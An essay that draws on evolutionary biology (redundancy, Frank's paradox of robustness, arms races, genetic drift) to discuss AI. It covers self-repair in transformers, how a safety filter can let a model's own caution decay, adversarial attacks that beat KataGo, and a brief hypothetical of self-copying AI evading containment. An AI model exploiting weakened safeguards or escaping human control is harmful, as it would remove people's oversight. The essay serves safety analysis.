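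Reznik and colleagues also asked whether robust networks see categories as people do. They generated 1,008 images on which two of the four networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be about half, because each choice agreed with one network and contradicted the other. Two other results are more informative. None of the four networks did clearly better than the rest, and 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the images agreed with people only 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

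## Redundancy and repair: how protection can weaken what it protects

Carlson and Doyle's planner had to forecast where sparks would fall to protect the forest efficiently. Organisms also have protection that needs less forecasting, because when one part fails, another can often do its job.

The simplest form of protection is redundancy, where an organism has spare copies of a part. If surgeons remove one of a person's kidneys, the other grows and does more work, and the person can live normally. In degeneracy, parts with different structures can do the same job. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally collected examples in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), including the immune system, where antibodies of different shapes can bind to the same target. The brain can similarly use different fuels. It normally runs on glucose, but during a long fast it gets much of its energy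 from ketones, which the liver makes from fat.

Identical copies share weaknesses, so a poison that damages one kidney will probably damage both. Identical copies also tend not to last in evolution. If two genes do exactly the same thing, either can break without harming the organism, so natural selection preserves only one of them. Michael Lynch and John Conery estimated in 2000 that most duplicated genes stop working within a few million years. Two different genes that can stand in for each other are more likely to survive, because each usually also has its own job.

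### The paradox of robustness

In *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* (2007), the biologist Steven Frank argues that something like the decay of duplicated genes happens wherever an organism gains a safeguard, because the safeguard makes failures in the parts it protects less harmful and so weakens selection on them. Those parts deteriorate, and the organism comes to depend on the safeguard. For example, glasses could lead to worse natural eyesight over many generations, even while people who wear them see better than their ancestors did.

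Suppose a body has one check against a type of fault and then evolves a second. Each misses 1% of these faults, independently of the other, so a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both. The first check then decays until it misses 10%.

| | Original check misses | Faults that get past both | Faults if the added check disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the addition | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
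| After the decay | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |

The body is still ten times safer than it was with one check, but if it now lost the added check, it would be ten times less safe than it was at the start.

A simple cost rule produces these figures. Let p be the share of faults that the original check misses and q the share that the added one misses. A fault that gets past both costs L, and maintaining the original check costs c/p, so halving its misses doubles its cost. The total is

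L · p · q + c/p

and it is lowest when p = √(c / (Lq)). Without the added check, q is 1. If c/L is 0.0001, the best value of p is then 1%. With an added check that misses 1%, the best value of p rises to 10%. Natural selection would therefore favour the decay, because the cheaper check saves more than the extra faults cost.

Frank's own model is of a receptor that must respond to one kind of molecule and ignore similar ones. The wrong molecules fall off the receptor faster, and δ measures how much faster. The receptor waits for a time τ before it signals, by which point most of the wrong molecules have gone. With suitable units, the right molecule stays long enough with probability e^(−τ), and a wrong one with probability e^(−(1+δ)τ). A receptor with δ = 2 and τ = 1 responds to 37% of right molecules and 5% of wrong ones. One with δ = 1 and τ = 2 responds to 13.5% and 1.8%. Both are about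 7.4 times as likely to respond to a right molecule as to a wrong one, so a longer wait can make up for a less selective receptor, though the cell then misses more of the right signals.

Frank added a fitness penalty for selectivity and let selectivity and waiting time evolve together. As he made wrong signals more harmful, the receptor ended up less selective than when he held the waiting time fixed. He gives two reasons why a protected part gets worse: a version that needs fewer resources becomes good enough, and harmful mutations accumulate because selection removes them more slowly. He expects the first to matter more, since mutation is usually a weak force.

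### Cancer, chaperones and hard disks

*Robustness and complexity* (Frank, 2023) applies the argument to cancer. Some genes limit cell division, and damaged cells often kill themselves before they can form a tumour. If a species evolved an additional way to kill such cells, faulty versions of the genes that limit division would do less harm and could become more common. Frank presents this as a thought experiment. Different tissues and species seem to have different numbers of defences, but this doesn't show that adding one made the others worse.

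Better evidence for hidden defects comes from Hsp90, a chaperone protein that helps other proteins fold into working shapes. Some variants of those proteins would misfold without it. In 1998 Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported that fruit flies with too little working Hsp90 developed many kinds of deformities, including misshapen eyes and wings. The kind of deformity depended on genetic variants that had no visible effect when Hsp90 worked normally. The flies clearly depended on Hsp90, but the experiment couldn't show that their ancestors' proteins had folded better before Hsp90 existed.

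Parts can also change in ways that save no resources. In some organisms, an editing process converts certain C's in RNA to U's before the cell uses the RNA to make protein. At those positions the DNA can specify either letter, so it drifts at random. If the organism then lost the editing process, some of its proteins would come out wrong. Biologists call this constructive neutral evolution. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* makes the related argument that quality control in complex cells compensates for many slightly harmful mutations and so lets more of them accumulate.

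Frank considers his logic so simple that it must be true, but he admits that compelling biological examples are hard to find, because a researcher would have to show when a new safeguard appeared and then trace the decline of the parts beneath it. His best example comes from computing. Companies once bought expensive, reliable hard disks because losing a disk could mean losing the data. A disk array spreads partly duplicated data over many disks, so a technician can replace a failed disk and the controller rebuilds its contents from the others. Designers of these arrays now choose cheaper disks that fail more often. This example shows that the economic argument works when people make the choices, which is weaker evidence about natural selection but quite relevant to AI companies.

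At the end of the 2023 paper, Frank speculates that repeated rounds of added protection and decay could have given cells many layers of densely connected controls, similar to those in deep networks. Artificial networks with many densely connected layers learn surprisingly well, even when they have enough capacity to memorise their training data. If such wiring helps learning in general, he suggests, it may also have helped life to adapt. Frank uses deep networks to explain evolution and does not predict that their layers will decay. Developers choose the number of layers before training begins, whereas in his account cells gain layers one safeguard at a time.

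### Self-repair in language models

Language models can also compensate for damage, although nobody designed them to. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to a running total that the model finally converts into a score, or logit, for every possible next word. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a block of other units called an MLP. Researchers can remove, or ablate, a component by replacing its output, for example with what it produced on unrelated text. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

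In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one layer's attention or MLP output at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Later layers compensated most when the researchers removed attention at the middle layers, restoring about 70% of the score that the leading word had lost. Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual, and the rest from MLPs that normally lower the word's score but now lowered it less.

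Other researchers had suggested that training with dropout, which randomly switches off units, causes models to develop self-repair. This model was trained without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent may occasionally break components during training, which would make backups useful.

Removing a whole layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models while the models processed general text. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next and sometimes exceeded the damage. Part of the repair came from a rescaling step rather than from backups. Before calculating the scores, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks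 the total, and dividing by a smaller number leaves everything that remains larger. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that this effect explains up to 30% of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda also found individual neurons that behaved like McGrath and colleagues' MLPs. Suppose a head adds x to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was what the components were for, but concluded that it may be a by-product.

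Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that such opposition, already present in the undamaged model, explains self-repair in general. They gave four models pairs of true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the model's verdict. Instead of just removing this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

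E(λ) = own + γλ

For 68 of the 81 components, the contribution changed steadily with the signal, and lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contribution at other strengths fairly well. A backup that switches on after damage would instead stay level until the signal became weak enough and then rise. In 52 of the 68, γ was negative, so the component opposed the signal, and did so less as the signal weakened. A remaining kidney, by contrast, does more work after the other is lost. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components with a recognisable link to words for truth or falsehood, so their sample can't rule out real backups elsewhere.

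Components also often oppose each other in normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven families of open models. The pattern was absent early in training and strengthened later. It didn't appear in GPT-2, where others have found self-repair, so it can't be the only source of self-repair.

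The amount of repair may also depend on a model's size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured how far the score for "Mary" as the next word exceeded the score for "John". They then removed enough attention heads to reduce this margin by 0.5 if the rest of the network did not respond. In the model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, slightly more than the loss. In the model with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the loss remained.

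Opposition to the right answer normally reduced the margin by 1.1 in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one, so the smaller model had more opposition to release. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot the answer and then correct themselves. They saw a similar trend when they stored the heads' weights less precisely, as companies do to make models cheaper to run. A compression method that seems harmless on a small model may therefore do more damage to a large one, although this evidence comes from one task and models far smaller than today's leading ones.

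Removing parts from a finished model can't show whether self-repair weakened those parts during training. It might have, because if later layers offset 70% of any change in a head's contribution, the gradient that reaches the head through the score is only about 30% as large as it would otherwise be. A smaller gradient slows learning but does not by itself damage the head. Biological parts decay under weak selection because mutations keep arising or because maintaining the parts takes resources. The closest equivalent in a network is a penalty on large weights, which pulls every weight towards zero unless the gradient counteracts the penalty.

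### A model behind a filter

Companies often run a separate filter on a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests corresponds to the original check in the example, and the filter to the added one. Frank's argument implies that the model's own caution will weaken once the filter is in place. Anyone who removes the filter or gets hold of the weights would then have a less safe model than the company would have built without a filter.

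Whether this happens depends on how the company uses the filter. If it adds the filter after training and leaves the weights alone, the model can't change. If the filter operates during reinforcement learning, the outcome depends on how the developers score blocked answers. When blocked answers carry no penalty, harmful answers lower the model's reward only if they get through. If the filter misses 1% of them, the average penalty for a harmful answer falls by a factor of 100, while the penalty for refusing a harmless request stays the same. Training would then favour a less cautious model. If developers penalise every blocked answer, training discourages the model from producing those answers.

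Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues pointed out the same problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their "shield" replaces a learner's unsafe actions with safe ones. If the learner gets the reward for the safe action, it never has to learn to avoid the unsafe one, and the shield must stay on after training.

The company can also cause the decay, as happened with disk arrays. Developers who test only the filtered system may spend less on safety training for the next version because the results still look good. This can happen without any change in the training method.

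A direct test would train two copies of a model in the same way, with the filter active for only one, and then compare them with the filter off. Shreesha and Levin (2023), in *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model*, did something similar with simulated embryos. Each embryo was a row of numbers, and its fitness depended on how close the numbers were to ascending order. Some embryos could swap neighbouring numbers before the program measured their fitness, but their offspring inherited only the original order.

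The population took more than 200 generations to reach perfect order without swaps, but fewer than six with up to 400 swaps per embryo. In the embryos that could repair themselves, the inherited order improved for a few generations and then levelled off, because further improvement no longer affected their fitness. This supports Frank's claim that repair weakens selection. However, the inherited order did not get worse, and the program gave embryos no advantage for having a poorer one. For an AI model, the equivalent would be safety training that stops improving the model because a filter catches the remaining errors.

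The two-check calculation also assumes that misses are independent. In general,

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(filter misses, given that the model missed)

If a company trains the model and the filter on similar examples, an unusual request may get past both. Suppose that each misses 1% of harmful requests, but the filter misses 30% of those the model misses. The combined failure rate is 0.3%, thirty times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. Using a filter that works differently from the model, as in biological degeneracy, should reduce how often both miss the same request.

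Relying on a filter can also hide a decline in the model's own performance. If the filter catches every additional request the model misses, the model's failure rate can rise from 1% to 10% while the pair still lets through 1 in 10,000. Training that penalises only what gets past both would tend to produce this pattern, since the model isn't penalised for missing requests that the filter catches. The company would see the change only by testing the model with the filter off. It could then retrain the model before removing the filter, whereas natural selection involves no such planning.

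## Arms races: opponents that adapt to each other

Predators and parasites can evolve in response to a defence, unlike a fire, which does not change when a forester clears a firebreak. If most rabbits in a valley become fast enough to outrun most foxes, the few faster foxes get most of the food and leave the most cubs. Over generations the foxes get faster, and the rabbits' advantage shrinks even though they run as fast as before.

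In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen used this idea to explain a pattern in the fossil record. In many groups of organisms, old lineages were about as likely to die out in a given period as new ones. If species simply became better suited to a fixed environment, the old lineages should have been safer. Van Valen proposed that a species' competitors, predators and parasites also improve, so it has to keep evolving just to hold its position. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

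Pond mud holds a record of one such race, between water fleas and a bacterium that infects them. Both leave dormant stages in the sediment, and in 2007 Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues revived some from layers of different ages. The bacteria were better at infecting water fleas from their own time than water fleas from a few years earlier. They had kept up with a changing host without becoming better at infecting water fleas in general.

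### Who has more to lose

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs described how an adaptation in one lineage can lead to a counter-adaptation in another, and so on in a runaway escalation. One of their explanations for why one side might get ahead is the life–dinner principle, which comes from a fable by Aesop in which the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Selection for speed should be stronger on rabbits, because a rabbit that loses the race dies, while a fox that loses can try again. Parasites are often in the rabbit's position, according to Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle*, because a parasite that loses to its host usually dies, while a host that loses is usually only weakened.

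The principle went largely untested in theory until McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put it into equations. Let each predator make a attacks a year, of which a share p succeed, and let there be r predators for each prey animal. Other causes kill prey at a rate μ₁ and predators at a rate μ₂. Predators also starve at a rate b/(ap), which rises as their hunting gets worse. The strength of selection is the proportional gain in lifespan from a small improvement in p:

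S_prey = ar / (μ₁ + apr)

S_predator = b / (bp + μ₂ap²)

Suppose that a predator attacks 100 times a year and succeeds one time in ten, that μ₁ and μ₂ are both 0.2, and that b is 1.

| Prey per predator | Attacks on each prey animal per year | S_prey | S_predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.3 |

A value of 7.1 means that an animal lives about 7% longer if its risk of dying in an attack is one percentage point lower. The life–dinner principle holds when there are 20 prey per predator. With 1,000, most prey animals die of other causes and the predators are under stronger selection, even though each attack still matters more to the prey. Biologists call this the rare-enemy principle. Prey usually outnumber their predators, so McLean and colleagues conclude that other factors can easily override the life–dinner principle.

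### Parasites inside a computer

Computer scientists have used arms races to find better designs. Hillis (1990) worked on sorting networks in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. A sorting network puts a list of numbers in order through a fixed series of comparisons, each of which swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order. Fewer comparisons make a better network. The best known network for 16 numbers needed 65 comparisons in 1962, and by 1969 people had reduced this to 60.

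Hillis bred a population of 65,536 sorting networks. He started each one with the same 32 comparisons that begin most of the best known designs and filled in the rest at random. The networks that sorted the most test lists correctly produced the next generation, with mutations. After a few hundred generations, the population tended to get stuck because any small change to a fairly good design made it worse. Most of the tests had also become too easy to distinguish good networks from better ones. The best network needed 65 comparisons.

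He then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and its score was the number that a nearby network failed to sort. When a flawed design became common, lists that exposed its flaw spread and the design lost its advantage. This produced a network with 61 comparisons, one more than the record. The comparison between runs isn't quite equal, because those with parasites could go on for tens of thousands of generations and the others for at most 5,000, but the populations without parasites had usually stopped improving long before their runs ended. Hillis took the idea from a biological theory, William Hamilton's argument that parasites help maintain genetic diversity in their hosts.

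Unlike Hillis, who chose how to score his networks and parasites, Ray (1991) used no scoring rule in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. He built Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions, and put in an 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Copying sometimes introduced errors, and the copies competed for memory and processor time. Programs could not overwrite each other's memory, but they could run each other's instructions.

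Parasites soon appeared. They were much shorter programs, so they reproduced quickly. They lacked some of the instructions for copying and, as *Evolving Parallel Computation* describes, ran their neighbours' code instead. Some hosts then evolved immunity. According to an account published by the arts festival Ars Electronica, an immune host discards the record of its own position and size, so a parasite that runs the same code loses its own record. The host has to measure itself again before each copy, which takes extra time. In some runs immune hosts nearly wiped out the parasites, until parasites evolved that also measured themselves again. Some hosts also took over the processor time of parasites that ran their code.

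Ray had not programmed any of these strategies. Copying, errors and a shared memory were enough to produce an arms race, although he had designed Tierra's machine language so that mutated programs would often still work.

### How an arms race can stop producing improvement

Evolving opponents can keep beating their predecessors without improving overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that plays rock gives way to one that plays paper, then to scissors, then to rock again. Forgetting makes this cycling more likely. Once nobody plays rock, nothing preserves the ability to beat it, and an old opponent can return and win. Selection can also stop working when one side always wins. If every parasite in Hillis's system had defeated every network, all the networks would have scored zero and selection could not have favored any of them. One remedy is to give parasites the highest score for winning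 only some of the time.

All these problems affect generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into fake pictures, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a picture is real. Training looks for

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

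where x is a real picture. The discriminator raises this quantity by telling real pictures from fakes, and the generator lowers it by making fakes that pass as real. If the generator matched the real pictures perfectly, the discriminator could do no better than answer ½ every time.

Loss of contact here means that the generator's gradient almost vanishes. The discriminator gives each picture a score s and converts it into the probability D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the picture is real. The generator is trained to lower log(1 − D), whose slope with respect to s is −D. If the discriminator gives every fake a 0.001 probability of being real, the generator's gradient is a thousandth of its largest possible size. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise log D instead, whose slope is 1 − D, or 0.999 in the same case.

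Circling and forgetting also occur in GANs. In 2016 Luke Metz and colleagues trained a GAN on points that formed eight clusters in a ring. The generator produced points in one cluster until the discriminator learned to reject them, then moved to another cluster, and never covered all eight at once. Also in 2016, Ashish Shrivastava and colleagues reduced such problems by also showing the discriminator fakes from earlier in training.

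A game with two numbers shows why the players can circle even when each always moves in the right direction. One player controls x and wants to lower f = xy, and the other controls y and wants to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0, where neither can gain by moving. The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so if both take a gradient step of size η at the same time,

x_new = x − ηy

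y_new = y + ηx

Squaring and adding the two lines gives

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

because the terms in xy cancel. With η = 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% a step, or about 2.7-fold in 100 steps. The players also go round the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, so they spiral outwards. Each makes the correct move against the opponent's present position, but by the time it has moved, the opponent has moved too.

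A small penalty for extreme positions reverses this. With an added penalty of 0.05x² for the first player and 0.05y² for the second, the squared distance shrinks by about 1% a step. The example is far simpler than a real GAN, whose players have millions of weights, but it shows that players can circle even with enough data and a correct program.

### Self-play and the game of Go

In self-play, a program trains by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Researchers used this method for draughts and backgammon, and later for chess, StarCraft II and Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture their opponent's stones. One might expect self-play to leave a program with few weaknesses, because exploiting them helps its opponent win.

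Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The adversary could find out what KataGo's network would do in any position, but had no access to its weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. It led KataGo to pass early, then passed too, which ended the game. It won under the computer rules because some of its stones lay in what KataGo had counted as territory. A human player would probably call this a technicality, so the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while that could still change the result. This adversary then lost all 1,000 games it played.

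They trained another adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo when KataGo played without search. Search helped KataGo, but even when it examined 10 million positions per move, which would take a powerful home computer over an hour, it lost 72% of 50 games.

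The adversary beat KataGo, and KataGo could beat professionals, but human amateurs beat the adversary, which makes this another rock-paper-scissors cycle. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the ring attack by studying the games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

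KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's games played against the latest adversary. In the other, they trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small patches of the board and so might misjudge a large ring, whereas a vision transformer can compare distant points directly.

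| Program under attack | Adversary | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
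| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating positions then prevented it from recapturing.

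Training KataGo against a fixed attack took little computing and worked almost perfectly, but a retrained attack usually succeeded again. Training the separate ring attack took less than 5% as much computing as training the program it beat. Many of the new attacks were slight variants of the old one. A person who understands the ring can defend against all these variants, but KataGo seems to have learned each one more or less separately.

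The defences did make attacks harder. KataGo already plays at a superhuman level when it searches 64 positions per move, so an adversary that wins only 4% of games when KataGo searches 4,096 is no great threat. Over the nine rounds of training, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing to find attacks as to train KataGo to resist them. They suggest that more efficient ways to find attacks might allow training against enough variants to make a Go program fully robust.

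The result for the vision transformer suggests that the convolutional network didn't cause the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play did. KataGo trained against copies of itself that had the same blind spot, so neither side learned to build the ring or to break it. This fits the rare-enemy principle, since attacks that rarely occur in training have little effect on the weights. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the program that had met adversaries in 18% of its games still lost to new ones.

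Language models have a similar record, in that attackers who adapt to their defences have repeatedly overcome them.

### Programs that fight for memory

Core War is a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share one simulated memory and try to crash each other. Ray doubted that Core War programs could evolve, and noted that almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code. Others later evolved warriors by random mutation, mostly in small versions of the game. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to make the mutations, because it could propose changes that were likely to leave a working program.

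The researchers began with fixed opponents. For each of 294 warriors written by people, they evolved a warrior to beat it, using 1,000 rounds of mutation and selection. As a group, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, so most were specialists, and brittle against opponents they had not evolved to beat.

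In the main experiment, each round produced a new warrior that had to do well against the winners of previous rounds. The surviving programs shared a fixed amount of score at every moment, so a warrior gained by staying alive and by eliminating others. Kumar and colleagues ran this 96 times from different starting warriors and tested each winner on 317 human-written programs. On average, winners from later rounds beat or tied with more of these programs. One of the best warriors evolved this way beat 80% and tied with another 4%.

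They also varied how many past winners a new warrior had to face. Warriors became more general even when they faced only the latest winner, but they often formed cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Facing the winners of up to ten earlier rounds reduced the number of these cycles by 77%.

Warriors from different runs gradually performed more alike against the test opponents, though their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, as when insects and mammals evolved eyes separately. The effect was weak and appeared only in the average over many runs.

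In the Core War experiment, unlike in a natural arms race, old warriors never changed. Each new warrior faced the previous round's opponents plus the latest winner. By the tenth round, that winner was only one of ten opponents, so the task changed less and less. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the value of keeping old opponents than about what happens when both sides adapt at once.

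### When the attackers are people

People who attack AI systems differ from foxes and parasites in ways that mostly favour the attackers. A person can study a defence and work out where it is likely to fail, whereas mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs. An attacker with a copy of the model can also practise in private, as the Go adversaries did against a frozen KataGo. Attackers can keep trying after thousands of failures, while a fox that failed so often would starve. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 5,000 attempts will produce at least one success 99.3% of the time.

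A released model with fixed weights doesn't evolve. Its developers may block an attack or retrain the model after they learn of it, but between updates only the attackers adapt. The life–dinner principle therefore gives poor guidance here, because it compares how strongly selection acts on two lineages that can both respond. It would put the company ahead, since an attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails and the company may lose a great deal when one succeeds. But the model can't respond until its next update, however much its developers have at stake.

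Developers have an advantage of their own because they can store every attack they have seen and test each new version against all of them. A species can lose its resistance to a parasite that has been absent for many generations, and old parasites are not available to test against, apart from rare cases like the pond mud. Tseng and colleagues found that after most rounds of their experiment, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest, because its training data still included games against them. An archive prevents forgetting and reduces circling, but it contains only attacks already found.

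The burden of a defence also affects natural and software arms races differently. An immune host in Tierra spent extra time on every copy it made, so it should lose out to faster hosts when parasites are rare. In a natural arms race, such burdens can limit escalation, much as the small penalty in the xy game stopped the spiral. A software defence may also carry a burden, but it stays in place when attacks stop, as does the resistance gained from adversarial training. Attackers can store an old method for years without any upkeep and try it again on a new model.

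The biological comparison would be much closer for AI systems that copied themselves without human control. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that any imperfect attempt to contain such systems would favour those best able to evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry agrees with them, but thinks that people still control which AI systems get copied, much as breeders control which dogs reproduce. If some systems escaped that control, he would expect a long contest without a final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and he notes that predators rarely kill off all their prey.

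This last comparison is weaker than it looks. Predators that depend on one kind of prey decline when it becomes scarce, which gives the survivors a chance to recover. But the brown tree snake eliminated most of Guam's forest birds partly because it could live on lizards when the birds ran out. A self-copying program would decline like the specialized predators only if it needed the systems it damaged.

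## Inbreeding: models trained on the output of models

Unlike the programs in Tierra, which copied themselves, a language model can have something like descendants because people publish what it writes and developers later collect those pages to train new models. In February 2023 the academic Jathan Sadowski called a system trained too heavily on such output "Habsburg AI", an "inbred mutant" with exaggerated features. Making Science Public's *‘Habsburg AI’* (2026) traces the phrase and related terms. Researchers at Rice and Stanford universities named the process, usually called model collapse, "model autophagy disorder" ("autophagy" means self-eating). They compared it to mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle.

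Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), had the model write 64 more tokens after each block, and trained the next model on these continuations alone. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

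They measured each model by its perplexity on real articles,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. Models trained on generated text did 20 to 28 points worse than that. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor.

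The later models wrote more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, along with some that it would almost never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. They attribute collapse mainly to finite samples, which leave things out. The other two causes they name are that a model may be unable to represent the data exactly and that training may not find the best fit.

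### Genetic drift

Biologists have studied the effects of finite samples for a century. In any population, some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. This causes genetic drift, in which the frequency of a gene variant changes by chance even if the variant makes no difference to survival.

The standard description is the Wright–Fisher model, named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. It starts with n copies of a gene. To make the next generation, one draws a copy at random, duplicates it, puts the original back, and repeats this until there are n new copies. A variant with frequency p keeps that frequency on average, but its frequency after one generation has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Eventually the variant either takes over, with probability p, or disappears. Once it has disappeared, only a mutation or an immigrant can bring it back.

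Peter Buri showed this in 1956 with 107 small populations of fruit flies. Each began with two equally common variants of an eye-colour gene, and in every generation Buri chose 16 flies at random from each population to parent the next. After 19 generations, more than half of the populations had lost one of the variants.

A model that learned the exact frequencies in n training examples and then generated n new examples would follow the same rule. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for the words in language models. For image models, it uses a version of the theory designed for continuous traits such as height, since pictures vary by degrees.

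The loss of variety can be calculated. Let H be the probability that two items drawn at random are different:

H = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

Choose two items from the new generation, putting the first back before choosing the second. The chance of choosing the same item twice is 1/n. Otherwise the two are independent draws from the previous generation and differ with probability H. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/n, and after t generations

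E[H_t] = H₀ (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

After 100 generations, samples of 100 keep about 37% of the diversity and samples of 1,000 keep about 90%.

With samples as large as those used to train language models, drift should therefore be slow. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that a word occurring λ times in the original data survives k rounds with probability of at least about

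1 − e^(−λ/k)

After 100 rounds, a word that started with 1,000 occurrences is almost certain to survive, but the formula's lower bound on the chance of survival for a word that started with ten is only about 10%. The result assumes that the learner reproduces the frequencies in its data almost perfectly.

The models in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment got worse much faster than this. The articles in the experiment contained about two million tokens, so over nine generations drift would remove less than a thousandth of one per cent of the diversity of single words. Rare phrases and facts have far fewer examples and would drift faster. The models also generated text using beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This works against rare text in every generation, so it is more like natural selection than drift.

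### Why inbreeding is a different process

Sadowski told Boyle (2024), in *Inbred, gibberish or just MAD?*, that his term "has aged very well". It is memorable, but the Habsburgs' medical problems had a different cause. A person has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and a harmful recessive variant causes disease only in someone with two copies of it. Related parents are more likely to carry the same variant and both pass it on. If the variant has frequency q, the share of children affected is

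q² + F q(1 − q)

where F is the probability that a child's two copies come from a single copy in a shared ancestor. In 2009 Gonzalo Alvarez and colleagues estimated F at about 0.25 for Charles II, the last Habsburg king of Spain, whose ancestors included many uncles who had married their nieces. For a variant with a frequency of 1%, this raises the risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 26 in 10,000.

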